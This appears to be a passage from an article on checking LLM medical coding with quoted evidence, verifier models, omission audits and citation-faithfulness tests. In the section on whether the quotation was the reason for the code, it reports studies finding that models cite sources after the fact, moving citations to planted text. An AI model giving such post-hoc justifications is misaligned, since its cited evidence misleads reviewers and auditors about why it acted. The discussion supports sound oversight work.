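Developers can prevent misquotation by having the model cite evidence by label instead of retyping it. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that predicts the codes of a patient's future admissions, and its model cites evidence by fixed labels such as "E1". A hospital's software could number every sentence in a record, have the model return a number and display the original sentence. The model could still choose an irrelevant sentence, but it couldn't change the wording.

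### Real quotations that don't support the code

An exact quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 invented questions about four medical guidelines and required them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. They then had another language model judge whether the quotations fully supported each claim. On a sample, its judgments agreed closely with those of two of the researchers (kappa 0.81 and 0.86).

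| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | The same, after adding text the model had read but not quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A check that required only a real quotation would have passed 98% of Opus 5's claims, but the quotations fully supported barely a third of all its claims. Most of the others had partial support. For example, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. The last column suggests that the model had usually read the missing evidence but hadn't quoted it.

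D62 can fail in the same way because its description has three parts: the patient has anaemia, the anaemia is acute, and bleeding caused it. If the doctor wrote only "anaemia", the quotation is real and relevant, but it supports D64.9, not D62. A hospital could require a quotation for each part of a code's description. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told the models that their quotations must support every point, most improved somewhat, but a gap remained.

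A short quotation can also reverse the meaning of the sentence it comes from. For example, "acute blood-loss anaemia" appears word for word in "no sign of acute blood-loss anaemia", so Yu's system checks for negation separately. Showing the reviewer the whole sentence would also help.

A second model can judge whether the evidence justifies the code. In *KREL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used MDACE records to measure the effect of such a verifier. Their software collects many candidate codes, shortens the list and then has GPT-4o compare each remaining code with the record, the evidence and some of the coding rules.

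| Stage | Codes per record | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| After shortening the list | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| After verification | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

On average, verification removed about 38 of the 44 wrong codes on each shortened list and less than one right code. About half of the remaining codes still didn't match the reference. GPT-4o both extracted the evidence and verified the codes, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. A different model might catch some of these, unless it makes the same mistakes, such as treating low haemoglobin as a diagnosis.

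The verifier may do better if it can compare similar codes. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, found that many wrong codes were closely related to the right one. A model might choose the code for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure when the patient has no heart failure. Their software adds a code's neighbours in the official list and index, and a model then picks the best match. This raised F1 by up to 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model. A verifier given D64.9 alongside D62 would be more likely to detect that the record doesn't contain the word "acute".

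### Codes with nothing to quote

The contract checks only claimed codes, so every line of a bill can be "supported" even if the bill leaves out an illness, such as the bowel patient's atrial fibrillation.

Systems that collect evidence before choosing codes could reveal some omissions. In *KREL*, for example, the model first lists the conditions it finds, and the verifier may then reject every candidate code for one of them. If the log kept "atrial fibrillation" with no code beside it, an auditor could search for all such gaps. A gap might be correct, because the condition may not have mattered during the stay, but a coder could check it quickly. The same log would show where the search had failed. In Chen, Zhou and colleagues' test, the search missed 27% of the reference codes, and the verifier could later recover hardly any of them.

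If the model misses a condition, it leaves neither a code nor a passage, and only independent coding of a random sample of whole records can reveal the omission. Möller's audit shows why cases that a system labels low priority still need checking. The software had given that label to 37,983 of 56,198 web pages. When another model reviewed 300 of these, it found a possible problem on 100. Möller chose pages that were more likely to have problems, and no person confirmed the findings, so the same share can't be assumed for the rest.

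### Was the quotation the reason for the code?

A model may assign a code first and select a suitable quotation afterwards. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. A quotation selected after the code can be correct without being faithful.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested the faithfulness of a model's citations. A small open model answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave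 the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models with further training that rewarded correct answers did no better overall. All four models have only 7 billion parameters and the questions weren't medical, so the rates may not apply to current coding systems.

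An unfaithful quotation may do no harm on a single bill. The woman in the next bed has a surgeon's diagnosis of acute blood-loss anaemia in her record, so D62 is correct however the model arrived at it. But if the model would have coded her from the haemoglobin result alone, it will repeat the error it made with the bowel patient, and quoting the surgeon's diagnosis hides that risk.

A hospital could test for the problem by deleting the surgeon's diagnosis from a copy of the record and running the model again. If the model still assigns D62, it can do so without a diagnosis. The hospital would have to delete every mention, because records often repeat a diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues describe a record in which a model selected "hypertension" in four places.

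A faithful quotation is only as reliable as the note it comes from. If an AI scribe wrongly added the diagnosis to the note, the quotation would pass the evidence gate and the second verifier's check, and D62 would still disappear when the tester deleted the diagnosis. The log should therefore show whether a person or an AI scribe drafted the passage, and link any scribe-drafted passage to the recording or transcript if the hospital has kept one.
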